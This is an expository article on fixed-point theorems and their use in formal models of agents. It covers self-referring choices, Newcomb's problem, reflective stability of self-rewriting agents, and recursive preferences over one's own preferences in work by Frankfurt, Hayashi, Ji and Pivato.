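# Fixed points in formal models of agents: preferences about one's own preferences, self-referring choices and reflective stability

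## Background: circular definitions, fixed points and agents that judge themselves

In economics, philosophy and computer science, an agent is a formal model of anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program. The standard model has three parts. A utility function scores how good each outcome is, or more loosely, a preference ordering ranks the outcomes. Beliefs assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The orthodox rule connecting them is to maximize expected utility. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Decision theory studies such rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a theory of how beliefs and desires cohere as much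 as of choice.

This model allows an agent to have attitudes about itself. A smoker may prefer not to want cigarettes, in which case the items ranked by the smoker's preference ordering include preference orderings. Someone weighing a job offer may have a belief about whether she will accept, and that belief may change how good the offer looks. A program that can edit its own code has to choose a successor (a later version of itself, or a new agent that it builds), and it judges the candidates by the standards that the edit might replace.

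*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses two characters to explain where the circularity comes from. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and seeing pixels in return. Because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of the environment she wants to improve. Her decision is therefore a fact about that environment, and a full account of it would include her reasoning.

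A recursive definition uses the thing it defines. Many such definitions are harmless. The factorial, for example, is defined by n! = n × (n − 1)! and 0! = 1, so each step leads to a smaller number until the calculation stops at 0. Descriptions of agents that judge themselves often have no such stopping point, so they may fit nothing, one thing or several.

### Fixed points: none, one or many

A fixed point of a function f is an input x that f returns unchanged, so f(x) = x. To study a recursive definition, one treats its right-hand side as a function and looks for that function's fixed points. Three small equations cover the possible outcomes.

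| Equation | Allowed values | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 − x | 0 and 1 only | none |
| x = 1 − x | every number from 0 to 1 | exactly one, x = ½ |
| x = x | every number from 0 to 1 | all of them |

If 0 means "false" and 1 means "true", the top line is the liar's sentence, "this sentence is false". It also describes an agent that always predicts its own actions correctly and goes out exactly when it predicts that it will stay in, which is impossible. The same function has a solution if values between 0 and 1 are allowed, which is why so many models of self-prediction use probabilities. The bottom line has the opposite problem. "I will do whatever I expect to do" is consistent with every action, so it doesn't determine which one the agent takes.

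When there are many fixed points, a model must include a further rule to pick one. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives the example of a function that adds the number 0 to any set of natural numbers. Every set that already contains 0 is a fixed point. Applying the function repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {0}, the smallest fixed point, but the rule of choosing the smallest is not part of the equation.

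### The diagonal argument and Lawvere's theorem

Georg Cantor found the classic way of showing that a self-description has no solution. Take a set A and suppose that someone proposes a list of yes-or-no functions on A, one for each member of A. If A contains just 0, 1 and 2, the list fits in a square table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| | at 0 | at 1 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| function 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
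| function 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| function 2 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 1, and flipping every entry gives 1, 0, 0. This new function differs from function 0 at 0, from function 1 at 1 and from function 2 at 2, so it is not on the list. Higuchi points out that a larger table does not help, because its flipped diagonal still differs from every row at that row's diagonal entry. The argument does not depend on the size of A, so for any set, finite or infinite, a list with one function per element leaves out some yes-or-no function on that set.

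If each agent in a set A either approves or disapproves of every agent in A, including itself, then no agent in A can approve of exactly those agents in A that disapprove of themselves. Such an agent would approve of itself if and only if it disapproved of itself. A model in which agents have attitudes to agents must therefore leave out some conceivable attitudes.

The mathematician F. William Lawvere published the general form in 1969. Let the entries of the table come from any set B, and write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. If every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point. The proof takes three steps:

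1. Define h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which is the diagonal with g applied to each entry.
2. By assumption h is one of the rows. Call it row a, so that E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Set x = a. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), and E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Cantor's result is the case where B is {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1. This g has no fixed point, so the complete table cannot exist. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky applies the same short argument to Russell's paradox, the liar and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He concludes that there are no paradoxes, only limits on what a system can express about itself. He also shows that the argument works along any path that changes at least one entry in every row, so the diagonal is just a convenient choice. He asks whether self-reference is really responsible for these results, and leaves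 the question open.

With ordinary sets and all functions between them, the theorem mostly rules out complete tables and rarely supplies a fixed point. Higuchi proves that a complete table then exists only if A has at least one member and B has exactly one. The theorem can supply more fixed points if the table has to list fewer functions. In Higuchi's worked example, the objects are sets of natural numbers, and the table has to list only those functions in which each number in the output depends on finitely many numbers being present in the input. A complete table of these functions exists, and each of them has a fixed point.

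### Programs that use their own source code

Computer programs give another restricted table. A program is a finite text, so one can number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, concerns procedures that rewrite programs. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the number of a program and always returns the number of a program. Then there is some e such that program e and program f(e) compute the same function, which means that f leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged.

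At a fixed point, the rewriting preserves the program's behavior but may change its text. For example, f(n) = n + 1 changes every number, yet for some n the programs numbered n and n + 1 do exactly the same thing.

The theorem's practical meaning is that a programmer may write "let s be my own source code" in the middle of a program and always find a way to make good on it. The simplest demonstration is a quine, a program that prints its own text without opening the file it sits in. Here is one in Python:

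```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is a template for the whole program, with a slot (`%r`) for the program's quoted string. The second line puts the template into its own slot, and the doubled percent sign comes out single. The output is the two lines above. A longer program can keep its own text instead of printing it, then measure the text, simulate it or look for proofs about what the program will do. *Embedded Agency* uses quining to let the code of an agent and the code of its universe refer to each other. Löb's theorem, a result about theories that reason about their own proofs, has strange effects in this set-up.

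Kleene's theorem is compatible with Cantor's because a program can run forever without returning anything. For example, there is a program that works out its own output and returns the opposite. When it runs, it simulates itself, the simulation starts a further simulation, and no output is ever produced. "No output" acts as a third value alongside 0 and 1, and it satisfies x = 1 − x because both sides are undefined. The drawback is that no program can tell in general which programs will halt, as another diagonal argument shows.

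### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

For quantities that vary continuously, such as probabilities and prices, the existence of a fixed point can follow from the shape of the space. Under L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a region of ordinary n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point if the region is non-empty, bounded, closed (it includes its edges) and convex (it includes the straight line between any two of its points).

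In one dimension, a graph shows this. The graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself lies in a square whose rising diagonal is the line y = x. It starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, f(x) = x.

If any one of these conditions fails, there may be no fixed point. A function that jumps, sending every number below ½ to 1 and every other number to 0, has none. A quarter turn of a flat ring is continuous, but the ring has a hole, and the turn moves every point. On the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, the function (x + 1)/2 has no fixed point because it moves every number closer to 1, which is excluded.

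Brouwer's theorem does not directly cover an agent that finds several options equally good, because "the best option" is then a set. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to functions that assign to each point x a set of points φ(x), where a fixed point is an x that belongs to its own set. The region must be as before, and each φ(x) must be non-empty and convex. The graph must also be closed, meaning that if points xₙ converge to x and members yₙ of φ(xₙ) converge to y, then y belongs to φ(x). For instance, if φ(x) is the interval from 1 − x/2 to 1 − x/4, every x from ⅔ to ⅘ is a fixed point, so the theorem guarantees existence but not uniqueness.

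A penalty kick shows why Kakutani's theorem requires convexity. Let p be the probability that the kicker will shoot left, and suppose the goalkeeper knows p and dives to the likelier side. If p is above ½, the kicker should shoot right, so the best p is 0. If p is below ½, the best p is 1. If p is exactly ½, both sides are equally good, so every mixture of them is equally good and φ(½) is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The only fixed point is p = ½. If the kicker can't use mixtures, φ(½) contains only the points 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set, and there is no fixed point. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in much this way to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize.

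### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for agents whose choices other people can foresee is due to the physicist William Newcomb. Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in if it foresaw one-boxing, and has left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

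| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good things are likely to be if the agent performs it, whereas causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it brings about. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines an evidential agent as one that picks the act a that maximizes E(U | A = a), the expected utility conditional on the act being a. A causal agent picks the a that maximizes E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention were to set the act to a.

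*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, uses a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy. Conditional on one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one box is worth $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is there with probability 0.01, so both boxes are worth $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. The causal agent reasons that the million is either in the box or not. If q is the probability that it is, one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the causal agent takes both.

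One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who walked away with the million could have had $1,000 more. They also offer the smoking lesion problem as a counterexample to evidential reasoning. In the usual version, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Evidential reasoning seems to recommend giving up this harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence of having the gene.

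Evidential decision theory also contains a circularity. The agent is supposed to choose its act by comparing the values of E(U | A = a), but those expectations describe a population of agents whose acts are already settled. Sjölander calls this a "touch of circularity" and resolves it by ordering the events in time. The agent's model of the world exists before the act and causes it, and the facts may later match the model. This works for an agent that is still unsure what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the harder case, in which an agent knows itself and its deterministic world so well that it gives probability zero to every act it will not take. Expected utility conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so the agent can't compare those acts with the one it will take.

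Sjölander asks which decision theory would be better to impose on a whole population, and finds that the answer depends on what information the predictor uses. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from evidential to causal decision theory raises the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing. The causal population does better only if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the two prizes, here 0.001. Causal agents come out $1,000 ahead if the predictor goes by age, sex and education, because the switch then doesn't affect the prediction, but they end up $999,000 behind if the predictor can detect the decision theory itself.

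### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

An agent that can rewrite itself can choose its decision theory, and two terms describe how it might judge the result. Both apply to a particular property of the agent, such as its goal or its rule of choice. An agent is reflectively consistent with respect to a property if it approves of a successor that shares that property. It is reflectively stable if it approves *only* of successors that share it.

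An expected-utility satisficer can be reflectively consistent without being reflectively stable. It has a threshold, say 10 units of utility, and it either does nothing or takes some action with an expected utility of at least 10, without caring which. Suppose that building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12. That meets the threshold, so the agent is reflectively consistent. Suppose that building a maximizer, which always goes for the highest expected utility available, has an expected utility of 30. That also meets the threshold, so the satisficer may replace itself with a maximizer, and it is not reflectively stable. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the contrasting example of an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. This agent builds only successors that want paperclips, because any others would make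 fewer, so a bad goal can be as stable as a good one.

Set-valued functions, the kind in Kakutani's theorem, fit these definitions well. Let φ(x) be the set of designs that an agent of design x would approve as its successor. A design x that belongs to φ(x) is a fixed point, and an agent with that design is reflectively consistent with respect to its whole design. Stability also requires that φ(x) contain no other design.

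A theorem in the online essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* suggests that the satisficer's trouble is typical. In its model, a retiring leader picks a successor, who then faces one of several scenarios. The leader's choices depend only on the outcome probabilities of the available options. The leader is stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same outcomes as the leader would, the leader's choice leads to those outcomes. Among such leaders, only expected utility maximizers are stable in every set-up of this kind. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the scenarios do not depend on who the successor is. Newcomb's predictor violates this assumption, because what it puts in the box depends on the agent it examines.

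### Why a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself

Suppose a causal decision theorist can edit its own code on Monday. The predictor reads the code on Tuesday and fills the boxes, and the agent chooses on Wednesday. If the agent doesn't edit its code, it will take both boxes, a 99% accurate predictor will probably have foreseen this, and the agent can expect $11,000. If it turns itself into a one-boxer, it can expect $990,000. Monday's edit causally affects what the predictor reads on Tuesday, so the agent should make the edit by its own causal standard, without any evidential reasoning. It should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so.

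If the same opportunity comes on Tuesday night, the advice reverses. The boxes are already full or empty, an edit can't alter them, and becoming a one-boxer would only cost $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein find the same reversal when an agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with a payoff of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Before the copying, under causal decision theory, the agent should become a cooperator, since the edit will reach both copies. After the copying, each copy has the same preferences as before, but it treats the other's move as independent of its own, declines the edit and defects. Soares and Fallenstein call the theory "unstable under reflection".

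*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the point in terms of policies, describing one-boxing as the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Many people seem to favour one-boxing for this reason. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes the million likely, and many of them agreed that this argument supports one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

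Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the instability counts against causal decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they write that one would expect the correct theory "to endorse its own use". Defenders of causal decision theory distinguish the act from the preparation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their position: cultivating a disposition to one-box can be rational even though one-boxing is not, just as two-boxing can be rational for someone who failed to prepare. This distinction has some merit. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the moon is hollow, acquiring the belief might be rational, but the belief would still be false. The Monday calculation proves that a causal decision theorist would rather not remain one. It doesn't prove that taking both boxes on Wednesday is a mistake unless we also assume that a correct theory of choice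 should endorse its own use.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent that a causal decision theorist would build by rewriting itself. This agent takes one box if the predictor examined it after it was created. Unlike an ordinary one-boxer, it takes both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would build, because no edit could have influenced that examination. Any agents that Son of CDT builds in turn also use the moment Son of CDT was created as their dividing line. The design therefore "tiles", unlike its parent's, meaning that it persists because agents that have it are not motivated to change it.

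## Preferences about preferences arranged in layers

The simplest way to describe preferences about preferences without circularity is to arrange them in layers. The bottom layer ranks ordinary outcomes, and each higher layer ranks only the preferences in the layer below. The standard example, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave in 1974, is a smoker who would rather not want cigarettes.

### Second-order desires

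In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes desires to do things (first-order desires) from desires to have or lack certain desires (second-order desires). He calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act that person's will.

Some second-order desires are desires to have a desire without acting on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients better, while being determined never to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. His unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that the craving moved him against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may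 feel the same two desires and reason just as cleverly about how to get the drug, but does not care which desire he acts on. For Frankfurt, only agents with second-order volitions are persons, and a person's will is free if it is the will that the person wants.

### The regress objection

This theory settles a conflict between two desires by appealing to a third. But the unwilling addict may have conflicting desires at the second level too. Perhaps part of him wants to remain the carefree sort of person who craves the drug. A third-order desire could settle that conflict, but it might conflict with another third-order desire, and Frankfurt accepts that the series has no theoretical limit. In 1975 Gary Watson objected to the theory by asking why a second-order volition, if it is just one more desire, represents the person any more than the craving does.

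Frankfurt's original answer is that a person can identify "decisively" with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can say that the question of a third-order desire does not arise. Watson thought this arbitrary, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) quotes the passage in full. I may decide to stop asking questions about my desires, but good questions may still remain.

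In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and compared ending reflection to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the total forever, but can reasonably stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect another check to give a different total. Likewise, a person may stop reflecting when their desires don't conflict and no conflict is expected.

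This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, since it gives a reason for stopping, but it answers the question about authority less well. A sum has a correct total, and agreement between checks is evidence that one has found it. It is not obvious what agreement between my second-order and third-order desires is evidence of. There may be a fact about what is worth wanting, but then that fact supplies the authority, whatever the order of the desire.

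In *Free Agency*, Watson separates valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. A motive gets its standing from its source, so the theory doesn't need a series of higher-order desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) nevertheless classes both Watson's and Frankfurt's theories as "coherentist". Both require only that a person's motives agree with some state of mind that represents the person's point of view, and on a strict version of this approach it doesn't matter how the person came to be in that state.

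Frankfurt's last answer, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), is "satisfaction". A person is satisfied with a desire if the whole psychic system has no tendency to change its condition. Since satisfaction is the absence of this tendency and not a further desire, no higher-order desire needs to endorse it. Peeters objects that this passive state fits badly with Frankfurt's picture of persons as active in forming their own wills.

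Satisfaction is a fixed point in the sense of the previous section, because reflection leaves the person's desires unchanged. It ends the regress, but there may be several such points. An addict who has stopped minding the addiction and one who has fully recovered may both have no inclination to change, and satisfaction alone is no basis for preferring either state.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a more everyday example. Someone considering adopting a child now prefers a life of close friendships and volunteering, and is glad to have those preferences. After adopting, the same person would prefer life as a parent and be glad of that. Asking which preferences one would prefer to have only moves the problem up a level, because the second-order preferences change too. Pettigrew also asks why the second-order preference should win. A smoker who wishes to give up cigarettes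 could restore harmony either by giving them up or by dropping the wish.

### Hayashi's successor selves

Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, spreads the layers out over time. He begins with a puzzle about someone who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she doesn't like such music now, listening to it seems a waste of time to her. If she already likes it, she has no taste to acquire. Hayashi's solution is that her present self cares about the welfare of her later self, who she expects will be happier with the taste, even though she doesn't enjoy the music yet.

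The model has periods 0, 1, …, T. In the last period, a preference ranks only items of consumption. In every earlier period t, the agent has a type θₜ, which is a complete ranking of triples (cₜ, zₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁). Here cₜ is what she consumes now, zₜ₊₁ is the course that her life takes from the next period on, and θₜ₊₁ is the type that she gives her successor. Hayashi imposes two axioms:

- **Separability.** Her present consumption makes no difference to how she ranks combinations of a future life and a future type.
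- **Dynamic consistency.** Once she has settled on a type for her successor, she ranks the successor's possible lives exactly as the successor will.

He proves that the layers satisfy these axioms if and only if utility functions of the following form represent them:

Uₜ(cₜ, zₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) = Wₜ(cₜ, φ(Uₜ₊₁(zₜ₊₁)))

Uₜ is the utility function of today's type, and Uₜ₊₁ is that of the successor's type. The function φ converts the successor's welfare into its value to the present self. It depends on both types and always increases with the successor's welfare. Wₜ combines this value with present consumption. Utility appears on both sides, so the definition is recursive. Like the factorial, it is still well defined, because the U on the right always belongs to a later period, and in period T utility depends on consumption alone.

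A small example with two periods shows how the equation puts a price on a taste. Tomorrow the agent will go to a pop concert or hear a string quartet, and today she can take a music course. Her successor's utilities would be:

| | Pop concert | String quartet |
|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 4 | 1 |
| With the course | 4 | 10 |

Suppose $10 of spending today is worth 1 unit of utility, and she discounts tomorrow's welfare by a factor of 0.9. Without the course, her successor chooses pop, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 today. With the course, her successor chooses the quartet. If φ leaves the successor's welfare unchanged, the quartet is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today, which is 5.4 more than pop, so she would pay up to $54 for the course. If she feels some distance from the music lover she would become, and φ halves that person's welfare, the quartet is worth 4.5 today and she would pay only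 $9. If φ cut that welfare to three tenths, the quartet would be worth 2.7, less than pop, and she would turn the course down even if it were free.

Her behavior does not fully reveal φ. A price of $9 is consistent with a successor who gets 10 units from the quartet and whose welfare she counts at half, but equally with one whose utilities are all half as large and whose welfare she counts in full. Hayashi proves in general that an outside observer cannot distinguish the two cases.

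Hayashi also treats a person who can invest in becoming more patient. This example has no last period, so something else must close the equation:

V(a, θ) = max {u(c) + θV(a′, θ′)}

V is the value of having wealth a and patience θ, where θ is the factor by which the person discounts the next period. The person picks the best feasible combination of consumption c, future wealth a′ and future patience θ′. V is now on both sides of the equation, with no later period in which it drops out, so the solution is a fixed point. Under standard conditions, discounting ensures that there is exactly one solution. If θ can never exceed 0.95 and two candidates for V differ by at most 1 anywhere, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most 0.95. Repeating this shrinks the gap towards zero, so two different bounded functions cannot both satisfy the equation.

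Even when V is unique, people can diverge in wealth and patience. In a continuous-time version from 2020, Hayashi found a line that divides combinations of wealth and patience into two groups. People who start above the line invest in patience, save more, and so become still more patient, while those who start below it lose both patience and wealth.

The patience example also assumes that φ leaves the successor's welfare unchanged. Suppose someone gets a utility of 1 in every period. The discounted total is 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 if θ is 0.5 and 10 if θ is 0.9, so it seems better to be patient. Subtracting 2 from the utility of every period changes no choice between streams of consumption for a person of fixed patience, but the totals become −2 and −10, and it seems better to be impatient. The wish to become patient therefore depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale, which ordinary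 choices do not reveal.

Hayashi's finite model ends the regress in period T, where there are no further preferences to judge. But nobody judges the agent's period-0 type, and Watson's question about authority applies to that type as much as to Frankfurt's volitions.

### Ji's preference over acts of choosing

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, uses only two layers. To prefer a preference, in Ji's sense, is to prefer behaving as if one held it. The model has a chooser, Bob, and a judge, Amy, who may be the same person. Amy ranks acts of choosing, written (x, A), where A is a menu and x is the option that Bob takes from it. At first Ji assumes that she doesn't care about the outcomes themselves. There are eight axioms:

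1. Amy cares only about Bob's favorite option on the menu, and not about how he ranks the rest.
2. She neither likes nor dislikes indifference as such. If Bob is indifferent between two options, she treats him as choosing the one she thinks better.
3. She can compare any two acts of choosing, and her comparisons are transitive.
4. If she prefers one act to another, she still does after each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third act.
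5. Her ranking has no sudden jumps.
6. When the menu contains every lottery, her ranking of Bob's choices follows an ideal preference that obeys expected utility theory.
7. The same ideal preference governs her ranking of choices within any other menu.
8. For any two menus, there is an option on each such that choosing the one is exactly as good as choosing the other.

The last axiom, which Ji calls Relativity, implies that all choices from one-option menus are equally good, since Bob's preferences play no part in them. It also excludes some attitudes that people may well have. For example, a mother who must choose which of her two children to rescue may feel that any choice would be worse than having no choice.

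The axioms hold if and only if the following formula represents Amy's ranking:

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

The function v measures how good an option is by Amy's ideal preference. The reference r(A) is an option, possibly a lottery over the items on the menu, such that choosing it is worth exactly as much as having no choice. Positive values of V suggest pride and negative values suggest guilt. Amy's ranking determines v up to the choice of zero and unit, and v then determines the value of the reference on every menu.

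In one of Ji's examples, a parent assigns a value of 10 to homework, 2 to playing outside and 0 to television. Bob can do homework or watch television, and he does homework 55% of the time, for an average value of 5.5. Cindy can play outside or watch television, and she always plays outside, for a value of 2. A purely "paternalistic" parent compares each child's average with the best option on that child's menu, so Bob scores 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 and Cindy scores 2 − 2 = 0. A purely "libertarian" parent compares it with the worst option, so Bob scores 5.5 and Cindy scores 2. Although the two parents have the same ideal, the paternalistic parent would reward Cindy and the libertarian parent would reward Bob.

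Such a judge is hard to observe because people usually care about outcomes as well. Ji's main illustration is a dictator game, in which one player divides money between himself and a passive recipient. The dictator admires generosity but expects himself to be selfish. If he can choose between $5 each and a split of $6 for himself and $4 for the other, taking the fair split has a value of 1 in the version of the model Ji uses here. If we add the option of $7 each, he will take it, but the value falls to 0 because he gives up neither money nor fairness. A dictator who secretly removed the $7 option beforehand would therefore show that he values the act of choosing. But Ji recognizes that the dictator might feel no pride after throwing away $2 for each player. An alternative is to combine choice data with people's reports of how they feel.

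Ji also proposes a test that does not require deleting options or relying on reports of feelings. The recipient sees what several dictators chose in earlier games, from menus they did not control, and picks one of them to divide the money. The recipient should rank first a dictator who chose the fair split when the selfish one was available, then a dictator who had only one option, and finally a dictator who chose the selfish split. This makes the axioms testable, but the test reveals a preference about other people's preferences, held for the sake of money, so it would not tell us whether a smoker minds being a smoker.

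Ji separates the model from Frankfurt's second-order desires for a related reason. Someone who never lights a cigarette behaves as if he preferred abstaining, so Amy has nothing to object to, although he may still want to be rid of the craving. The regress also returns when an observer uses the model to judge welfare. A mother may tell her son to clean his room knowing that he will play with his phone and feel guilty, because she thinks the guilt will help him mature. To decide whether she has done him good, the observer needs a view about her preferences over his preferences, and that view is a third layer.

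### Hierarchies of preferences in game theory

In game theory, Larry Epstein and Tan Wang (1996), Alfredo Di Tillio (2008), and Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Satoru Takahashi (2017) study a different kind of preference hierarchy, which describes what players think about one another. At the bottom level, each player ranks bets on an uncertain fact, such as whether a field contains oil. At the next level, each player also ranks bets on the other players' bottom-level preferences, and so on. A hierarchy like this can represent the players' views without assuming that their beliefs take the form of probabilities.

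Suppose Ann prefers a ticket that pays $10 if Bob is cautious to one that pays $10 if he is reckless. If she cares only about the money, her choice suggests that she thinks Bob is probably cautious, not that she thinks caution is a better trait to have. Unlike Frankfurt's addict, Hayashi's music student and Ji's Amy, the agents in these hierarchies don't rank preferences as better or worse to have.

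### What layers cannot express

A smoker who has thought hard about his life might conclude that, of all the outlooks he could have, he would choose the one he is judging by. This conclusion is part of the outlook it approves of, so it can't belong to a layer above that outlook. In a finite stack of layers, nothing ranks the top one. An infinite stack has no top, but each layer still ranks only what is below it, so no layer ranks the whole stack. Hayashi's example without a last period comes closest to a preference that ranks itself, since a patient person can prefer to have a patient successor, but that person is choosing tomorrow's preference and takes today's as given. For a preference to rank itself, it must be one of the items it ranks, as in Pivato's *Universal recursive preference structures* (2024).

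## Preferences that rank themselves: Pivato's recursive preference structures

An agent who always gets what she most prefers, but had no say in what she prefers, does not seem fully autonomous. In a talk from June 2024, Pivato, an economist at the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, compares her to Sisyphus, forever struggling up a slope she did not choose. Choosing her own preferences would seem to require second-order preferences, choosing those would require third-order preferences, and so on. Pivato avoids this regress by doing without separate levels of preferences. He calls each set of preferences the agent could have a type, and each type ranks all the types, including itself. He asks how an ideally rational agent could choose among the types, and leaves aside how people's preferences actually form.

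The model first appeared in a 2023 companion paper, *Autonomy and metapreferences*. According to Pivato's announcement, *Three related papers on autonomy, recursive preferences, and continuous preferences*, that paper develops both the recursive model and a "hierarchical" one, with preferences of second, third and higher order. In January 2026, the publication index RePEc listed no journal version of either paper.

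### Types, outcomes and pairs

Let X be a set of outcomes and T a set of types. A pair (t, x) means being type t with outcome x. T × X is the set of all such pairs, and Pref(T × X) is the set of admissible preferences over them. A recursive preference structure is a function p from T to Pref(T × X), so it gives each type a preference over these pairs.

Pivato uses whisky to explain why the items must be pairs. Scott prefers scotch to bourbon, and Bob prefers bourbon to scotch. A rational agent evaluates her situation as a whole instead of ranking drinks and tastes separately, so she can sensibly ask whether it is better to be Scott with a bourbon or Bob with a scotch. In the table below, Scott has the ranking from Pivato's example, and Bob has its mirror image.

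| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's ranking | Scott with scotch | Bob with bourbon | Bob with scotch | Scott with bourbon |
| Bob's ranking | Bob with bourbon | Scott with scotch | Scott with bourbon | Bob with scotch |

Scott's ranking of the two pairs in which he remains Scott shows his ordinary taste, which is for scotch. His ranking also includes the judgment that bourbon would be better if he were Bob.

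An admissible preference is a strict partial order, so it has no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked, for instance because the agent finds them incommensurable. Two unranked things aren't necessarily equally good. Someone may have no preference between two cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar, and still prefer unsweetened coffee to coffee with thousands of grains. A type may also leave some pairs out of consideration.

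### More preferences than types

Two types and two outcomes make four pairs, and four items have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 complete strict rankings. Scott and Bob have two of them, so no type has the other 22. Adding a third type doesn't help, because it makes six pairs, which have 720 rankings. Allowing incomplete rankings makes the shortage worse, since four items have 219 partial orders.

Pivato calls a structure *fully autonomous* if every admissible preference over T × X belongs to some type. If all partial orders are admissible and there are at least two outcomes, Cantor's theorem rules out full autonomy, even for infinite T.

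We can find one of the missing preferences with a diagonal argument. Suppose a contrarian called Connie thinks that everyone is better off with the drink they like less. By her ranking, Scott is better off with bourbon and Bob with scotch. But Connie is one of the types she ranks. If she prefers scotch, then by her own rule she is better off with bourbon, so she prefers bourbon. Starting with bourbon leads to the same contradiction. She can avoid it by having no preference between the drinks, much as x = 1 − x has the solution ½ once intermediate values are allowed. A stricter contrarian, who also thinks that people with no preference are better off with scotch, can't avoid the contradiction, so no type can hold that view, whatever T contains.

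### Continuous preferences

Full autonomy becomes possible if preferences must be continuous to be admissible. Continuity requires a notion of closeness between types and between outcomes. A preference is continuous if, whenever it ranks one pair above another, it also ranks every pair sufficiently close to the better one above every pair sufficiently close to the worse one.

Pivato also requires T and X to be compact Hausdorff spaces. Roughly, any two different points in such a space have neighborhoods that don't overlap, and a sequence of points can't go off to infinity or approach a missing endpoint. Examples include any finite set and the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints.

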